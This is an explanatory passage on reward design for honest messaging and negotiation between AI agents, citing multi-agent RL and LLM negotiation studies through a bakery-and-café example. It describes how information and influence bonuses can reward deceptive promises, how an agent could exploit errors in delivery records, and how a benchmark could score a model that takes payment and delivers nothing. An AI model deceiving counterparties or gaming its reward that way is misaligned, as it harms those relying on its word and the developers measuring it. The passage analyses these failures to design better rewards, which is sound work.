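Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a training bonus on each side. The speaker's bonus rewards messages that depend on what the speaker has seen. A standard measure of this is the mutual information between the message M and the observation X,

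I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the bakery's oven works half of the time. If its agent says "Friday" when the oven works and "no bread" when it doesn't, the message carries one bit. If it always says "Friday", the message carries none. The listener's bonus rewards acting differently from how it would have acted without the message.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a speaker for changing what others did. They argued that this should encourage useful messages, because a listener will learn to ignore a speaker whose messages do not help it.

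Neither kind of bonus requires honesty. If the bakery's agent says "Friday" only when the oven is broken and "no bread" only when it works, its message still carries one bit of information. A café that had learned this code could use the message, but one that took the words literally would be wrong every time. Influence is even easier to gain dishonestly. If a promise raises the chance that the café pays from 20% to 90%, the bakery's agent has influenced the café heavily whether or not it delivers. A café that meets the bakery only once, and uses a model that already tends to believe promises, has little chance to learn to ignore useless messages.

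In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a game based on *Among Us*, in which a crew tries to identify a hidden impostor through discussion. Crew members were trained to predict the impostor's identity from the conversation, and were rewarded for messages that raised the probability other crew members assigned to the real impostor. The crew won about twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning. This reward works because the game's software records who the impostor is.

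For a promise, the truth becomes known when the delivery is due. A developer could therefore reward the bakery's agent for improving the café's forecast. Let the café's estimate that bread will arrive be p before the message and q after it, and let o be 1 if the bread arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

(p − o)² − (q − o)².

Suppose a promise raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. If the bakery delivers, the agent earns 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. If it doesn't, the agent earns 0.25 − 0.81 = −0.56. With weight w on this reward, and profit as before, delivering is better than cheating when

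2 + 0.24w > 3 − 0.56w,

or w > 1.25. An agent that warns the café also earns 0.24w if the estimate falls to 0.1, but its profit is only 1, so delivering remains the best choice. The reward also discourages vagueness if a vague message raises the café's expectations. It does require a reliable record of deliveries, and the agent could exploit any error in that record.

Piche and colleagues changed the training method for social dilemmas to account for how an agent's choices affect the other agents' learning. They did not reward messages. The resulting models cooperated more but were still hard for greedy agents to exploit, including in a game that required the players to talk. The method addresses how agents treat partners they will influence over time, but it does not directly reward keeping a stated promise.

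### What counts as a good deal

Even the simplest reward, for negotiating a good deal, is hard to measure, because a program can't check a negotiation the way it can check a proof. Suppose the bakery needs at least €220 a week and the café would pay up to €280. At €265, the bakery gets €45 of the €60 to be shared. Its agent may have bargained well, or the café's agent may have given in too easily. If the bakery needs €290, the right result is no deal, and a developer who rewards every agreement teaches the agent to accept a loss.

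*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, addresses this by replacing the other side with a program. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, the researchers know the program's hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining style, so they can calculate the best available strategy and compare each model with it. They can also tell a model these hidden facts. If it then does much better, it had trouble inferring them, and if it still does badly, it had trouble using them.

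Zhang and colleagues had thirteen models each play 1,800 negotiations. They measured how much of the available gain each model captured, how often it reached deals that were possible, and how much it gained from those deals. They also measured how often it accepted deals it should have refused, how accurately it judged the other side, and how often it broke the rules of the negotiation. The leading models reached nearly all the possible deals but differed considerably on the other measures, which counting deals alone would not have shown.

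TERMS-Bench stops when the parties agree on a price. A model that would keep the money and deliver nothing could still get a perfect score, so the benchmark can be used to reward a model for negotiating good terms but not for keeping the agreement.

Requiring agents to spell out their trades might be a simpler way to improve deals. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had its own priorities. In some negotiations, both agents had to write down before every offer what they would give up, what they wanted in return, and the resulting package.

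The template did not produce better deals. Each side scored 0 at its walk-away point and 1 at its ideal outcome. When both agents knew the other's priorities, their combined score was 1.17 without the template and 1.16 with it. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, but that increase may be due to chance. Each condition had only 100 negotiations, and failure rates varied even between two runs of the same basic condition, without the template or any information about priorities, from 13% to 5%.

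The agents struggled to use what they knew. Sellers that were given the buyer's priorities identified them correctly, but tended to offer the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. They ended up slightly worse off than sellers that did not know the buyer's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues found that individual offers often made sense as trades but did not fit together over several turns. The agents ran on open-weight models from 2025, and stronger models may plan better. For the café and the bakery, an offer such as "if you pay early, I will deliver early" makes the exchange clear, but each agent still has to work out whether the exchange is worth making.
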